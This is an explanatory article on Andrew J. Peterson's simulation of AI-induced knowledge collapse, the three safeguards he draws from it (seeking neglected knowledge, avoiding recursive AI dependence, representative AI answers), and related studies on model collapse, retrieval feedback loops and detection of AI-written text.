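# Andrew J. Peterson's proposed safeguards against AI-induced knowledge collapse

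## Peterson's model and the three conditions he draws from it

Knowledge collapse is a proposed long-term side effect of artificial intelligence (AI) in which the range of things a society knows, and thinks worth knowing, narrows as people come to rely on easily obtained AI answers. The term in this sense comes from Andrew J. Peterson, an assistant professor at the University of Poitiers in France. His paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, came out as a preprint in April 2024 and in the journal *AI & Society* in January 2025.

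Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous variety of writing, but their answers tend towards the common view. A single such answer does little harm and is often what the user wanted. Peterson worries about a society in which most people get much of their information this way, and he built a small computer simulation to find out when that becomes harmful. From it he draws three conditions that limit the damage.

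### What the term covers

Peterson informally defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, along with a narrowing of the information they consider accessible and useful. He includes perception because a document in an archive helps no one if everyone thinks it isn't worth the trip.

An appendix defines knowledge collapse more exactly. Peterson separates the knowledge that human communities once shared from the part of it that people alive today could still look up. The Romans shared a recipe for concrete, for example, but nobody can consult it now. A still narrower category, which he calls human working knowledge, is what comes to mind when someone has a problem to solve. Edison's team tried thousands of filament materials for the light bulb, and Peterson points out that the practical bulb might have come later if they had not thought of bamboo.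 He also defines a community's "epistemic horizon" as whatever it considers possible to know and worth knowing. Collapse is the shrinking of working knowledge and of the horizon relative to what people once knew, so it can happen even if no books are lost.

Knowledge collapse resembles model collapse, which affects AI models rather than people. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when developers train models indiscriminately on the output of earlier models, the rare content of the original data disappears. Peterson reprints an example from their earlier work in which, after nine generations of models, a prompt about medieval church towers produces a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Unlike models, people can choose their sources, and some may look for rare knowledge if it becomes scarce and therefore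 valuable. Peterson uses the simulation to explore whether enough of them will do so.

Economists have since used the same term differently. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), AI advice replaces the learning efforts through which people add to the common stock of general knowledge. Collapse there means that this stock gradually disappears, according to the summary in the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). Peterson's collapse is a loss of breadth, which can happen even while people keep acquiring plenty of information.

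### One round of the simulation

Peterson models all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve. Common knowledge is in the middle, and rare, specialised or eccentric knowledge, here called "tail knowledge", is in the thin ends, or tails. The curve is a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than a normal curve.

In each round, each of 25 people buys a full sample, an AI sample or nothing. A full sample is a piece of knowledge from anywhere on the curve, at full price, like what someone learns by reading a whole book or spending weeks in an archive. An AI sample is cheaper but comes only from the middle of the curve, like a two-paragraph AI summary of the book. The discount factor is the AI sample's price as a share of the full price, so 0.8 means 20% cheaper. The cutoff is how far from the middle an AI sample can reach, in standard deviations, the usual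 measure of a curve's spread.

The community knows the true curve only through public knowledge, an estimate based on its 100 most recent samples. The technique, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump at each sample and adds the bumps together. If all 25 people buy, the 100 samples cover only the last four rounds. Peterson reports that changing the number of samples has a trivial effect, although larger values can distort public knowledge.

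To measure how wrong the community is, he uses the Hellinger distance between public knowledge and the true curve:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

Here p and q are the two curves. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

A buyer earns the amount by which her sample reduces the distance between public knowledge and the truth. In Peterson's example, a sample that moves public knowledge from 0.5 to 0.4 from the truth earns her 0.1. The simulation then multiplies this payoff by a factor that varies from person to person and can be read as ability or as optimism about innovation. Peterson compares the arrangement to a patent, where the inventor earns money to the extent that the invention is new and the public gets the knowledge in exchange.

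So private reward depends on the truth, but entry into public knowledge does not. Every sample goes into the pool of 100 and counts the same, including one that earned its buyer nothing or moved the public curve the wrong way. Peterson justifies this by arguing that the public faces too many claims to assess each one, and so forms its consensus from the sum of all voices. As a result, cheap AI can do harm in the model even though every AI sample is a piece of the truth, because too many samples from the middle make the middle look like the whole distribution.

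A discount on AI samples can change a buyer's choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she expects a full sample to be worth 1.20 to her and an AI sample 1.05, and the full price is 1. With no discount, she gains 0.20 from the full sample and 0.05 from the AI sample, so she chooses the full sample. If the AI sample costs 0.80, she gains 0.25 from it and switches, although she still thinks the full sample is worth more. As others switch too, the tails of public knowledge thin out, and a sample from the tails would do more to correct public knowledge. Once she expects a full sample to be worth more than 1.25, she switches back. This response can limit the loss of knowledge in the model, but only if people notice the change in value soon enough.

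How soon they notice depends on the learning rate. Nobody can foresee what a sample will be worth, so people go by the payoffs that full and AI samples earned in the round before, which everyone can see, and shift their estimates part of the way towards them. The formula in the preprint seems to contain a slip:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (old estimate − observed payoff)

As printed, the formula raises an estimate that was too high. With an old estimate of 0.10, an observed payoff of 0.04 and a learning rate of 0.05, it gives 0.103, when learning from experience should give 0.097. Swapping the two terms in the bracket fixes this. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because Peterson finds that faster learning brings public knowledge closer to the truth, as one would expect from the corrected version.

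The last part of the model is the generation, a point at which newcomers take existing public knowledge for all knowledge. From then on, even full samples come from the curve the newcomers inherited, which may be narrower than the original, and the cutoff for AI samples moves with it. Peterson says the newcomers may be people, who assume that their predecessors would have pursued any worthwhile line of inquiry. He mentions early Christian writers such as Basilides, whom we know only through texts denouncing them. The newcomers may instead be AI systems that work from one another's output, as when a user reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on Wikipedia pages editors had revised with AI. In that case, a generation could pass very quickly.

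The model's results depend heavily on two of these assumptions. The payoff rule rewards people for getting closer to a truth that nobody in a real society can observe, so the brake probably works better in the model than it would in practice. Peterson partly concedes this in the appendix, where he says that a community cannot directly see the limits of its own horizon and that unbounded optimism about rational correction "may be shortsighted". The other assumption, that tail knowledge is always part of the truth and losing it is always a loss, makes the model too pessimistic. Real eccentric opinion includes a lot that is false, and a summary that leaves it out may help the reader.

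### Results at the default settings

The default version sets the cutoff at 0.75 standard deviations, starts a new generation every 10 rounds and uses a learning rate of 0.05. These settings are fairly harsh. About 55% of a normal distribution lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, so AI samples miss nearly half of what there is to know. If the value of full samples undergoes a lasting change, people learning at a rate of 0.05 will have corrected only about 40% of the resulting error in their estimates after ten rounds, when the next generation arrives.

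Peterson reports how far public knowledge is from the truth after nine generations:

| Price of an AI sample | Discount factor | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Even with no discount, the distance between the public curve and the truth is not zero, because a hundred samples never reproduce a curve exactly and people still buy an occasional AI sample, just often enough to learn that it is worth less. By the same formula, a public curve with the right shape inside the default cutoff and nothing outside it would be about 0.5 from the truth. When AI samples are half price, the distance rises most of the way to 0.5.

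Peterson summarises the two discounted cases as "2.3 or 3.2 times further away from the truth". For the 20% discount, 0.22 divided by 0.09 is 2.4, and rounding in the published distances can account for the difference from 2.3. For the 50% discount, 0.40 divided by 0.09 is about 4.4, and no rounding of the two distances brings the ratio below 4. Counting only the increase over the starting distance gives a figure near 3.2, but the same method gives about 1.4 for the 20% discount instead of 2.3. The abstract of the 2025 journal version repeats the 2.3 and gives no ratio for the 50% discount. Peterson's *Replication Code* (2025) covers the simulation results, so rerunning it could settle the matter. Until then, the distances are safer to quote than the 3.2. If anything, the error understates his case, since the larger discount does more damage than the text claims.

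The appendix also gives a stricter, mathematical definition of collapse, in which the spread of the curve shrinks towards zero over time until all knowledge sits at a single point. Such a curve would be at distance 1 from the truth. The default runs end far short of that and are better described as serious narrowing.

To test whether the result depends on how much knowledge starts in the tails, Peterson ran the model with much fatter tails (3 degrees of freedom) and with a nearly normal curve (9,999 degrees of freedom). Fatter tails make the outcome worse, as one would expect when there is more to lose, but mainly when the discount factor is below 0.7, meaning AI samples are more than 30% cheaper. The nearly normal curve gives broadly the same results as the default. Peterson concludes that tail width matters less than the other settings, which is reassuring because nobody knows how fat the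 tails of human knowledge are.

The distances in Peterson's model are not measurements. He calls the curve "simply a metaphor", chosen because its properties are well known and because it has a large centre and long tails. He does not claim that truth lies along a single line, and he does not estimate the price gap, the cutoff or the learning rate from data about real readers and AI systems. The figure of 2.3 therefore depends on one set of assumptions and cannot serve as a forecast. We can reasonably use the model to learn the direction in which each setting pushes the result, and perhaps which settings matter most.

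### The three conditions

Peterson argues that the harm is smaller to the extent that three conditions hold, and each condition corresponds to a setting in his model.

| Condition | Setting that stands for it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| People are aware that niche, specialised and eccentric knowledge may be valuable, and keep seeking it out | Learning rate | 0.05 |
| AI systems do not depend on one another's output, and there are no other generational effects | Generations | One every 10 rounds |
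| AI answers represent the full range of knowledge as well as possible | Cutoff | 0.75 standard deviations |

Some of the conditions match the model's settings better than others. The cutoff is the best match, because raising it lets AI samples reach further into the tails, which is roughly what a more representative answer would do. The generation setting is broader than its condition's main concern, since it covers young people who inherit a narrow view of the world as well as AI systems that rely on each other's output. A rule about how engineers connect AI systems would not address how young people inherit that view.

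The learning rate is the loosest match because it measures how quickly people respond to payoffs they have already seen. Someone can value neglected knowledge without any such evidence, out of curiosity or because a university pays her to, and the model has no parameter for that. Quick learning also won't lead someone to seek out neglected knowledge if she correctly learns that the cheap summary is better value for her, regardless of its effect on public knowledge.

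A fourth setting is the price gap between full and AI samples. Peterson does not list it among his conditions, although his headline result comes from varying it. With the other settings at their defaults, removing the AI discount alone reduces the distance from 0.22 to 0.09. Some of his practical proposals work through this price gap. A public subsidy for scholarship makes full samples cheaper for buyers, and a limit on the use of AI acts much like a higher price for AI samples.

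## Seeking out neglected knowledge and limiting reliance on AI

People in the model can reverse a narrowing because neglected knowledge becomes more valuable. A sample earns its buyer most where the public curve is too low. Peterson's distance formula implies that the payoff from one small sample is roughly proportional to

√(p(x)/q(x)) − (1 − H²)

Here x is the point on the curve where the sample falls, p is the true curve, q is the public curve and H is the current distance between them. Suppose H is 0.40, as in the default version when AI samples are half price. A sample from a region where the public curve is only a quarter as high as the true curve earns about seven times as much as one from a region where the two match. Where the public curve is more than about 40% too high, another sample increases the distance and earns a negative reward.

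A buyer can't choose to sample only from the tails. She pays for a sample from the full distribution, and more than half the time it gives her something a cheaper AI sample could have provided. But only full samples reach the tails, so their average value rises as knowledge from the tails becomes scarcer.

Some buyers respond sooner than others because the personal multiplier on their payoffs is higher. Under Peterson's distribution, someone at the 90th percentile needs only about half the difference in value that the median person needs before paying extra for a full sample, while someone at the 10th percentile needs nearly twice as much as the median person. The recovery therefore starts with a minority, as one might expect among real scholars and enthusiasts.

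### How fast people need to learn

The higher value of full samples helps only if people's estimates catch up with it. With the apparent sign error in the updating rule corrected, each round removes a fixed share of whatever error remains, and the learning rate is that share. Peterson tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. If payoffs held steady, people would correct the following shares of an initial error:

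| Learning rate | Corrected after 10 rounds | Corrected after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.05 (default) | 40% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 65% | Almost all |

Each simulation lasts 100 rounds, so people with the lowest learning rate barely learn. They resemble someone who decides what AI is good for after first trying it and never reconsiders.

Peterson finds that public knowledge ends up further from the truth when people learn slowly and when AI samples are cheap. Fast learning can offset a large price gap, and slow learning does little harm when the gap is small, presumably because few people would give up full samples for a small discount. AI answers are unlikely to become more expensive, so the practical hope is to help people learn faster, for example by publishing comparisons of AI summaries with the works they summarise.

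### Whether readers can tell what they are missing

This result depends on feedback that real readers rarely get. Someone who reads only a summary of a history book can't tell whether it left out a chapter that would have changed her mind.

Peterson supports his assumption by saying that anyone who experiments with AI summaries develops a sense of when the summary is good enough and when to go to the source. That seems right for tasks with a visible outcome, such as code that runs or crashes. It seems doubtful for questions about history or ethics, where a narrow answer can satisfy the reader completely. Readers also judge what is "good enough" for their own purposes, and a summary can serve those purposes well while adding one more copy of the common view to public knowledge.

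The people in the model also don't know why AI samples are less valuable. Peterson notes that if they knew their samples came from a truncated distribution, they could use the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method, to reconstruct the full distribution. He leaves this out because there is no known practical way to recover the source knowledge from AI output. A warning label such as "this summary omits minority views" has the same limitation, since it gives readers a reason to look elsewhere but no idea of what they would find.

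In his appendix, where he warns about unbounded optimism, Peterson explains why the evidence may come too late. A community can't tell that its picture of the tails is too thin until something happens that it had thought almost impossible. He gives the example of a doctor tracing an infection that crossed over from animals, who asks the patient only about the species that come to mind. If she has never needed to think of the right species before, she has seen no payoff from knowing about it, so nothing has prompted her to learn about it, however quickly she learns from payoffs.

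### When people check the AI's answer

Another simulation shows what people gain by checking what AI tells them. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) starts from a puzzle that Alan Rogers described in 1988. In its version, 1,000 simulated people live in a world where the best way to behave occasionally changes. Each person can try to work it out alone, which carries a small penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time once that penalty is included, or copy someone else without a penalty. As more people copy, fewer make new discoveries, and the copied behaviour goes out of date. Copying spreads until it works no better than learning alone. At that point, about 58% of the population has the right behaviour, the same as if nobody could copy.

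When Collins and colleagues add an AI system that learns from the whole population and that anyone can copy for free, the figure stays at 58%. They then try two ways of limiting reliance on the AI, with very different results.

One safeguard is to make the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone. This greatly reduces the use of AI but does not change collective understanding. The other is to let people look at the AI's answer, reject it if it is bad and then work the problem out themselves. This raises collective understanding, although the gain is smaller in a world that changes very fast. For example, if the AI is right 58% of the time and a person working alone is right 63% of the time, someone who tries the AI first and falls back on her own effort is right about 84% of the time, because she fails only if both fail.

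This result supports Peterson's proposal that people keep seeking out knowledge more than it supports restricting AI use as such. But the checkers in this simulation always recognise a bad answer, an advantage much like the one his buyers have. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes their strategy as relearning "after a failed copy", but a real reader may not know that the copy failed. The simulation also has only one right behaviour at a time and measures how many people are correct, so it can't show whether checking preserves a wide range of knowledge.

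Collins and colleagues also consider whether relying on AI makes people worse at learning alone. They assume each use of the AI cuts a person's chance of success on her own by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by more than half. Collective understanding then falls below the level that checkers reach when their skills stay intact. It stays high if people can also learn from other humans, which costs more but causes no loss of skill, because the population gradually moves to the human teachers. Peterson's model doesn't include this loss of skill. If it did, full samples would become harder to use the longer people went without them, and a late rise in their value might bring fewer people back.

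### One reader for every hundred

Peterson calls for safeguards against "widespread or complete reliance" on AI, though he says that his work does not justify a ban. He suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, someone should read the book itself, in the hope that she can report what the summaries distort or oversimplify.

He does not test this ratio, but a simplified version of his model gives an idea of its effect. Take a normal curve with the default cutoff of 0.75 standard deviations, and ignore both generations and the smoothing of samples. The variance, a measure of spread, of the AI samples is then about 17% of the variance of the whole curve. Full samples have all of it. Because both kinds centre on the same point, the variance of a mixture is simply the weighted average, which for one full sample in a hundred is 0.99 × 17% + 0.01 × 100%, or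 about 18%. These figures, and the distances that go with them, are not Peterson's:

| Share of full samples | Variance kept | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.51 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 0.37 |
| Half | 59% | 0.17 |
| All | 100% | 0 |

One full sample in a hundred barely increases the spread of public knowledge. It has a somewhat larger effect on the distance, which is especially sensitive to regions that public knowledge leaves almost empty. Even that small gain is unreliable in the full model, where public knowledge consists of only 100 samples. A single full sample has a 55% chance of falling inside the cutoff and adding nothing from the tails.

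This test is not quite fair, because Peterson's reader is supposed to correct what the other hundred people believe, and nobody in his model can do that. The model counts every sample equally, so she has one vote in a hundred however carefully she has read. The variance would reach 59% only if what she learns counted as much as everything the summary readers learn combined. A good book review can come close to that much influence, and so can an expert whose complaint leads a developer to fix an answer. The proposal's success therefore depends much more on how widely her corrections spread than on the exact ratio.

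A ratio also gives the least protection where tail knowledge needs it most. A bestseller will easily have one reader for every hundred people who see a summary, but an obscure monograph whose summary reaches twenty people would meet that standard with no readers. A minimum of one informed reader per work, regardless of audience size, would fit Peterson's purpose better and is compatible with his phrase about a human "somewhere". Professional training already imposes a similar minimum in a few fields. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* points out that minimum years of medical training maintain a baseline of learning, and doctors must complete them however good AI summaries become.

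### Subsidies and the income of journalists

The other practical measure Peterson attaches to this condition is public funding. He suggests, but does not simulate, extending the model so that society can choose to subsidise tail knowledge. He notes that governments arguably do this already when they support academic and artistic work that the market would underprovide.

The model's closest test of subsidies is the price gap between full samples and discounted AI ones. A 20% subsidy on full samples would cancel a 20% AI discount, and removing that discount more than halves the distance from the truth in the default version. The subsidy might do slightly better, since it would also draw in people who would otherwise buy nothing. The model therefore supports subsidies fairly strongly, provided they are large enough to close the gap.

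In practice the gap may be very large. If a summary takes two minutes to read and the book takes ten hours, the summary takes about a third of 1% of the time, while the lowest AI price that Peterson plots is 10% of the full price. No discount on books would make up the difference. A subsidy would have to pay for the reader's time, which is roughly what a university does when it employs a historian. Few people can have such posts, so, as with the one reader in a hundred, their corrections would still have to reach everyone else.

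A funder could improve on the model by paying specifically for work on neglected subjects, instead of for samples from the whole distribution. But it would need to know which subjects are wrongly neglected, and funders overlook the same subjects as their contemporaries. Spreading some grants widely, including to projects that reviewers find odd, would be a reasonable hedge.

Peterson also wants attention to how AI affects the revenue of journalists who produce information rather than merely pass it on. For example, if people get the substance of a local paper's reporting from an AI answer, the paper loses the readers and income that paid a reporter to attend the council meeting. The next meeting may then go unreported, leaving no story for readers to seek out. The model can't be used to judge how serious this problem is because its full samples never run out. It includes people's willingness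 to pay for knowledge but not the people who supply it. Peterson doesn't propose a particular remedy, such as licence fees or a levy on AI companies.

### Remedies from a different model of collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar propose different policies because their model of knowledge collapse works differently. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, someone who works through a problem learns about her own case and, as a by-product, adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. AI advice tells her about her own case, so she makes less effort and contributes less. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge shrinks but survives. If effort falls by more, general knowledge can pass a tipping point and dwindle to nothing.

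Because accurate advice discourages effort, one of their remedies is to make AI less precise. A regulator would add random noise to its recommendations and permanently cap their accuracy at the level best for long-run welfare. No cap is needed while AI is less accurate than that level. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first impose a temporary moratorium to make people learn for themselves until that knowledge recovered.

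This remedy does not transfer well to Peterson's model. Noisier AI samples would bring smaller returns, so people would eventually buy fewer of them. But those they still bought would enter public knowledge at full weight, including the noise. Peterson wants AI answers to improve by covering more of the curve, whereas in the economists' model better personal advice causes the problem.

Their other remedy is to improve the pooling of what people learn. The Stone Center gives public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare, both by increasing the stock of general knowledge and by making a collapse less likely, but its returns diminish strongly. Once pooling is extensive, the level of AI accuracy that society can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of pooling capacity, so each equal step in accuracy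 requires multiplying that capacity by the same factor. If AI keeps improving, its accuracy could therefore exceed the tolerable level even as pooling improves.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that deliberately imprecise AI is politically infeasible. No developer has an incentive to degrade its product, and one that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals. An international agreement would have to define accuracy, which has many dimensions, and verify it across borders. The countries that lead in AI would also have little interest in a cap. Kallel and El Louadi allow two partial exceptions. Individual professions could set rules for their own fields, as several already do for advice, and regulators could require warnings like those on medicines.

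Kallel and El Louadi criticize the economists' model and mention Peterson only as someone who had already named the problem. Their objection mostly doesn't apply to his proposals, since he doesn't ask anyone to make AI worse. One country can pay for scholarship or support its newspapers without waiting for the others. A general limit on how much people use AI would be harder, because developers earn money from that use and would have much the same reasons to resist.

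Kallel and El Louadi prefer the pooling remedy for similar reasons, and want universities, professional bodies and open repositories to collect and validate human knowledge. Such pools already seem to be losing contributors. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of that discussion may have moved to private channels, where it helps only the people involved.

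How well these institutions served Peterson's purposes would depend largely on what they accepted as validated. Strict standards would keep out errors, which his model ignores, but could also keep out the eccentric and unfashionable knowledge he most wants people to be able to find. An archive that keeps unconfirmed material and clearly labels it would serve both aims better than one that discards it.

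## Keeping AI systems from building on one another's output

Archives matter more in Peterson's model because each generation learns from the last. Once newcomers inherit a narrower distribution of public knowledge, even samples from the full distribution become narrower, and AI samples are cut off closer to the center.

A simplified worst case, with figures that are not Peterson's, shows how this can build up. In this case, everyone draws only AI samples from a normal curve with the default cutoff, and each new generation inherits a normal curve with the same spread as those samples.

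| Generation | Reach of AI samples, in original standard deviations | Share of original knowledge within that reach | Chance that a full sample falls outside the first cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 55% | 45% |
| Second | 0.31 | 25% | 7% |
| Third | 0.13 | 10% | Almost none |

Narrowing is slower in the full model, where some people still buy full samples and the smoothing step spreads the public curve out a little.

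Peterson compares runs without generations to runs in which a new generation arrives every 3, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Without generations, the tails beyond the cutoff thin out, but the loss then stays stable, so he doesn't count it as collapse. With generations, the distance increases sharply, and how often they arrive makes no significant difference. Peterson doesn't explain this result, which is surprising because a 100-round run has about 33 turnovers when generations arrive every 3 rounds and only four or five when they arrive every 20. Perhaps the first few turnovers cause most of the increase, in which case merely slowing the reuse of AI text would achieve little.

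Generations of people can lose knowledge in the same way as chains of AI systems. Peterson wonders whether astronomers would have more readily reconsidered Aristarchus's sun-centred system, from the third century BCE, if earlier scholars had not neglected his works.

### Why seekers need original sources

Seeking out neglected knowledge is a weaker safeguard when the sources themselves draw on AI output. Someone who pays full price for a book gains little if its author worked from AI summaries. In Peterson's model, full samples are then no longer worth their extra cost, and people who learn quickly are the first to notice and switch to the cheaper AI samples.

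Seeking therefore prevents knowledge loss much better than it reverses it. With no AI discount, public knowledge stays close to the truth through nine generations because each generation inherits a nearly complete curve. Once the curve has narrowed, nobody in the model can recover the missing part.

In real life, forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered, because a library may hold a book that nobody has opened for a century. The model has no such store outside public knowledge, so it can't show how valuable original sources are.

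Peterson's practical advice is mostly for people who build AI systems. He says they should avoid arrangements in which one model or agent answers from another's summary, and should at least make a "concerted effort" to tell human text from AI text. He also wants to preserve access to original texts, and suggests well-designed retrieval, in which an AI system looks up documents and answers from them, as one way to do so.

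### How much human text a chain of models needs

Nam H. Le of the University of Vermont measured the loss along chains of models in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. The main experiment used a very simple language model that predicts each word largely from the two before it. The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model learned from a text of the same length, made up of the previous model's output and, in some chains, newly drawn sentences from the book. After 12 generations, Le counted how many of the rare words in the first text were still present, with rare meaning outside the 1,000 most frequent:

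| Training text for each generation | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Rare words in the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | None | 0.20 |
| 10% fresh human text | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 30% fresh human text | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 50% fresh human text | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| All past data kept | Not reported | 1.00 |

A little human text goes a long way here because copying carries over much of what earlier fresh text supplied. Le describes this with a formula, which for unchanging knowledge is:

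next share = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × current share

Here φ is the share of rare words that fresh text supplies, and σ is the fraction of the others that copying preserves. With 10% fresh text, φ is 0.15, and working back from the result gives a σ of about 0.82. The chain holds steady at 0.49 because 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.82 × 0.49 is about 0.49. Without fresh text, rare words disappear by chance, as rare surnames do in a small village.

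The loss was smaller with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model, when every generation started from the original pretrained version. Chains with no fresh text kept 59% of their rare words after ten generations, and 10% fresh text raised that to 69%. The pretrained model seems to act as a reserve of human writing outside the chain. A developer who keeps a clean early model, or its training data, has some similar protection.

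Selecting AI output for its resemblance to typical human text can be worse than not selecting at all. In the simple model, 2% of the rare words remained when Le kept the sentences most typical of human text, compared with 20% when half the sentences were discarded at random. A developer who cleans AI text this way would remove the knowledge that Peterson wants to protect.

Le also tested what happens when the truth changes, which it never does in Peterson's model. Le trained OPT-125m on where 2,000 fictional people lived, and 40% of them moved between generations. With 30% fresh text, chains in which the same model was trained further named an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% when all the text was fresh. Keeping all past data protects rare words, but it would presumably also preserve old addresses unless the documents carry dates that the system uses.

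### Who writes the fresh text

These remedies depend on people continuing to find things out and write them down. Le argues that AI weakens their reason to do so. Suppose a right answer is worth 1. Someone who finds it out herself is always right but spends effort *c*, so she gains 1 − *c*. Someone who asks an AI model spends almost no effort and gains, on average, an amount equal to the model's accuracy.

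More people ask the model as long as its accuracy exceeds 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of finding out for themselves. But they then write down what it told them, so the next model has less fresh information to learn from and is less accurate. People stop switching to the model when its accuracy equals 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.3, the model ends up 70% accurate whatever its design, and people are no better off than if it didn't exist. Collins and colleagues started from the same puzzle, but here the models train on what people write.

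By the same argument, if 5% of facts change each generation and copying is otherwise perfect, the system needs about 12% of its training text to come from people who found things out for themselves. If the model directly writes half the text, about 25% of people must do original work to supply that 12%. If the model writes more than 88%, people write too little to supply it, and the model is no longer worth consulting.

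Subsidies look useful in this model too. By Le's formulas, cutting the cost of finding out for oneself from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise eventual accuracy from 70% to 80%, and the share of original text from 12% to 21%. If people can check an answer at a cost of 0.05, and find out for themselves when it is wrong, accuracy settles even higher, at about 93%.

Le's most pessimistic conclusion, that nobody gains from AI, depends on everyone having the same cost of learning. When Le lets costs vary from 0 to 0.6 and the model writes 30% of the text, the average person gains 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI, and people with the highest costs benefit most. Le has not tested this part of the work with trained models or real users. It also treats all facts alike, so it shows whether answers are right but not whether rare knowledge survives.

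### When retrieval finds the AI's own answers

Checking an answer against a source helps only if the source didn't come from the same AI. Retrieval can widen the range of answers, as researchers in Copenhagen have found, but it has the same weakness because the effect depends on what it retrieves.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested what happens when AI systems retrieve articles written from their own earlier answers. They used 1,019 questions, some asking for comparisons, such as the best Twitch streamers, and others for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Each simulation began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In every round, a model used the current pages to answer the question ten times, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which were added to those pages or replaced them.

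Comparison questions counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items, and advice questions when every pair of answers checked said essentially the same thing. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the shares of collapsed questions were:

| What happens to the articles | Comparison questions, start | Comparison questions, end | Advice questions, start | Advice questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They replace all the pages each round | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
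| One replaces one page each round | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| One joins a pool that the system searches | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also affected, although Gemini somewhat less. No collapse occurred without the added articles.

When Druck and Smith replaced one page with an article based on a model's own answers, 23% of comparison questions collapsed, not far below the 29% when they replaced every page. After one replacement, the models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. These articles tended to answer the question more directly, but even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, they got 2.9 times as many citations as the others.

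Items that few of the first answers mentioned were the most likely to disappear, which is the loss of tail knowledge that Peterson describes. Chance also played a part. *Half-Life* appeared in all ten first-round answers to a question about the best video games, but in none by round ten. When Druck and Smith ran the streamer question nine times, different names remained each time. On the real web, the process would happen only once, so everyone would be left with the same items.

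The experiment is harsher than the web in one important way, because nobody publishes new human articles while it runs. Druck and Smith do not claim to have shown that such a collapse is under way. But even the version with a search tool usually collapsed, though the original pages remained available. Retrieval preserves access to original texts only if something keeps them near the top of the results.

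### Whether a variety of models helps

If a model's own output is the main danger, a wider variety of models might help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round of training, they pooled and shuffled everything the models had written and divided it among them for the next round. They measured how well the models predicted unseen human text.

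One model with all the data did best when Hodel and West counted only the first two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. With models almost three times the size, the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the AI text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but the pattern remained.

This complicates Peterson's advice to avoid recursive dependence. All these models depended on AI text, but they did better when it came from models trained on different text. Adding more copies trained on the same text did not prevent collapse. The benefit may therefore not extend to commercial systems, which are trained on much the same internet text.

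There is also contrary evidence from a simulation by Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Druck and Smith, in which different models that shared a store of documents came to resemble one another. Models that predict human text well also don't necessarily give a wide range of answers, so the benefit for tail knowledge is plausible but unproven.

Hodel and West suggest that governments monitor how similar models are to one another, subsidise specialised ones that use less common data, and perhaps limit the dominance of a few models. The subsidies seem most useful for Peterson's purposes, since a model trained on regional archives, for example, would add knowledge that the others lack.

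### Telling human text from AI text

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language web pages collected since 2021. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they may not be typical. In samples from 2026, the share was about 9% on .com sites and 1% on .edu and .gov sites, so .edu and .gov sites are a reasonable place to look for human-written sources.

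AI systems may draw on AI-generated text more often than these figures suggest. Using a different detector, Druck and Smith classified as AI-generated 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026. Many of those questions ask for the best product or service, which marketers often write about. The share was lower for advice questions, at 27.5%.

Detectors are better at estimating totals than at judging single pages. The Pew Research Center compared its detector with a commercial version from the same company. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but mostly because both classed the great majority as human. If they flagged similar numbers of pages, the published agreement scores imply that each missed about a third of the pages the other flagged. In Druck and Smith's simulations, one article can start a collapse, so a filter with that error rate would offer limited protection.

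Marking AI text when a system produces it could be more reliable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. Standard editing, such as spelling correction, is exempt.

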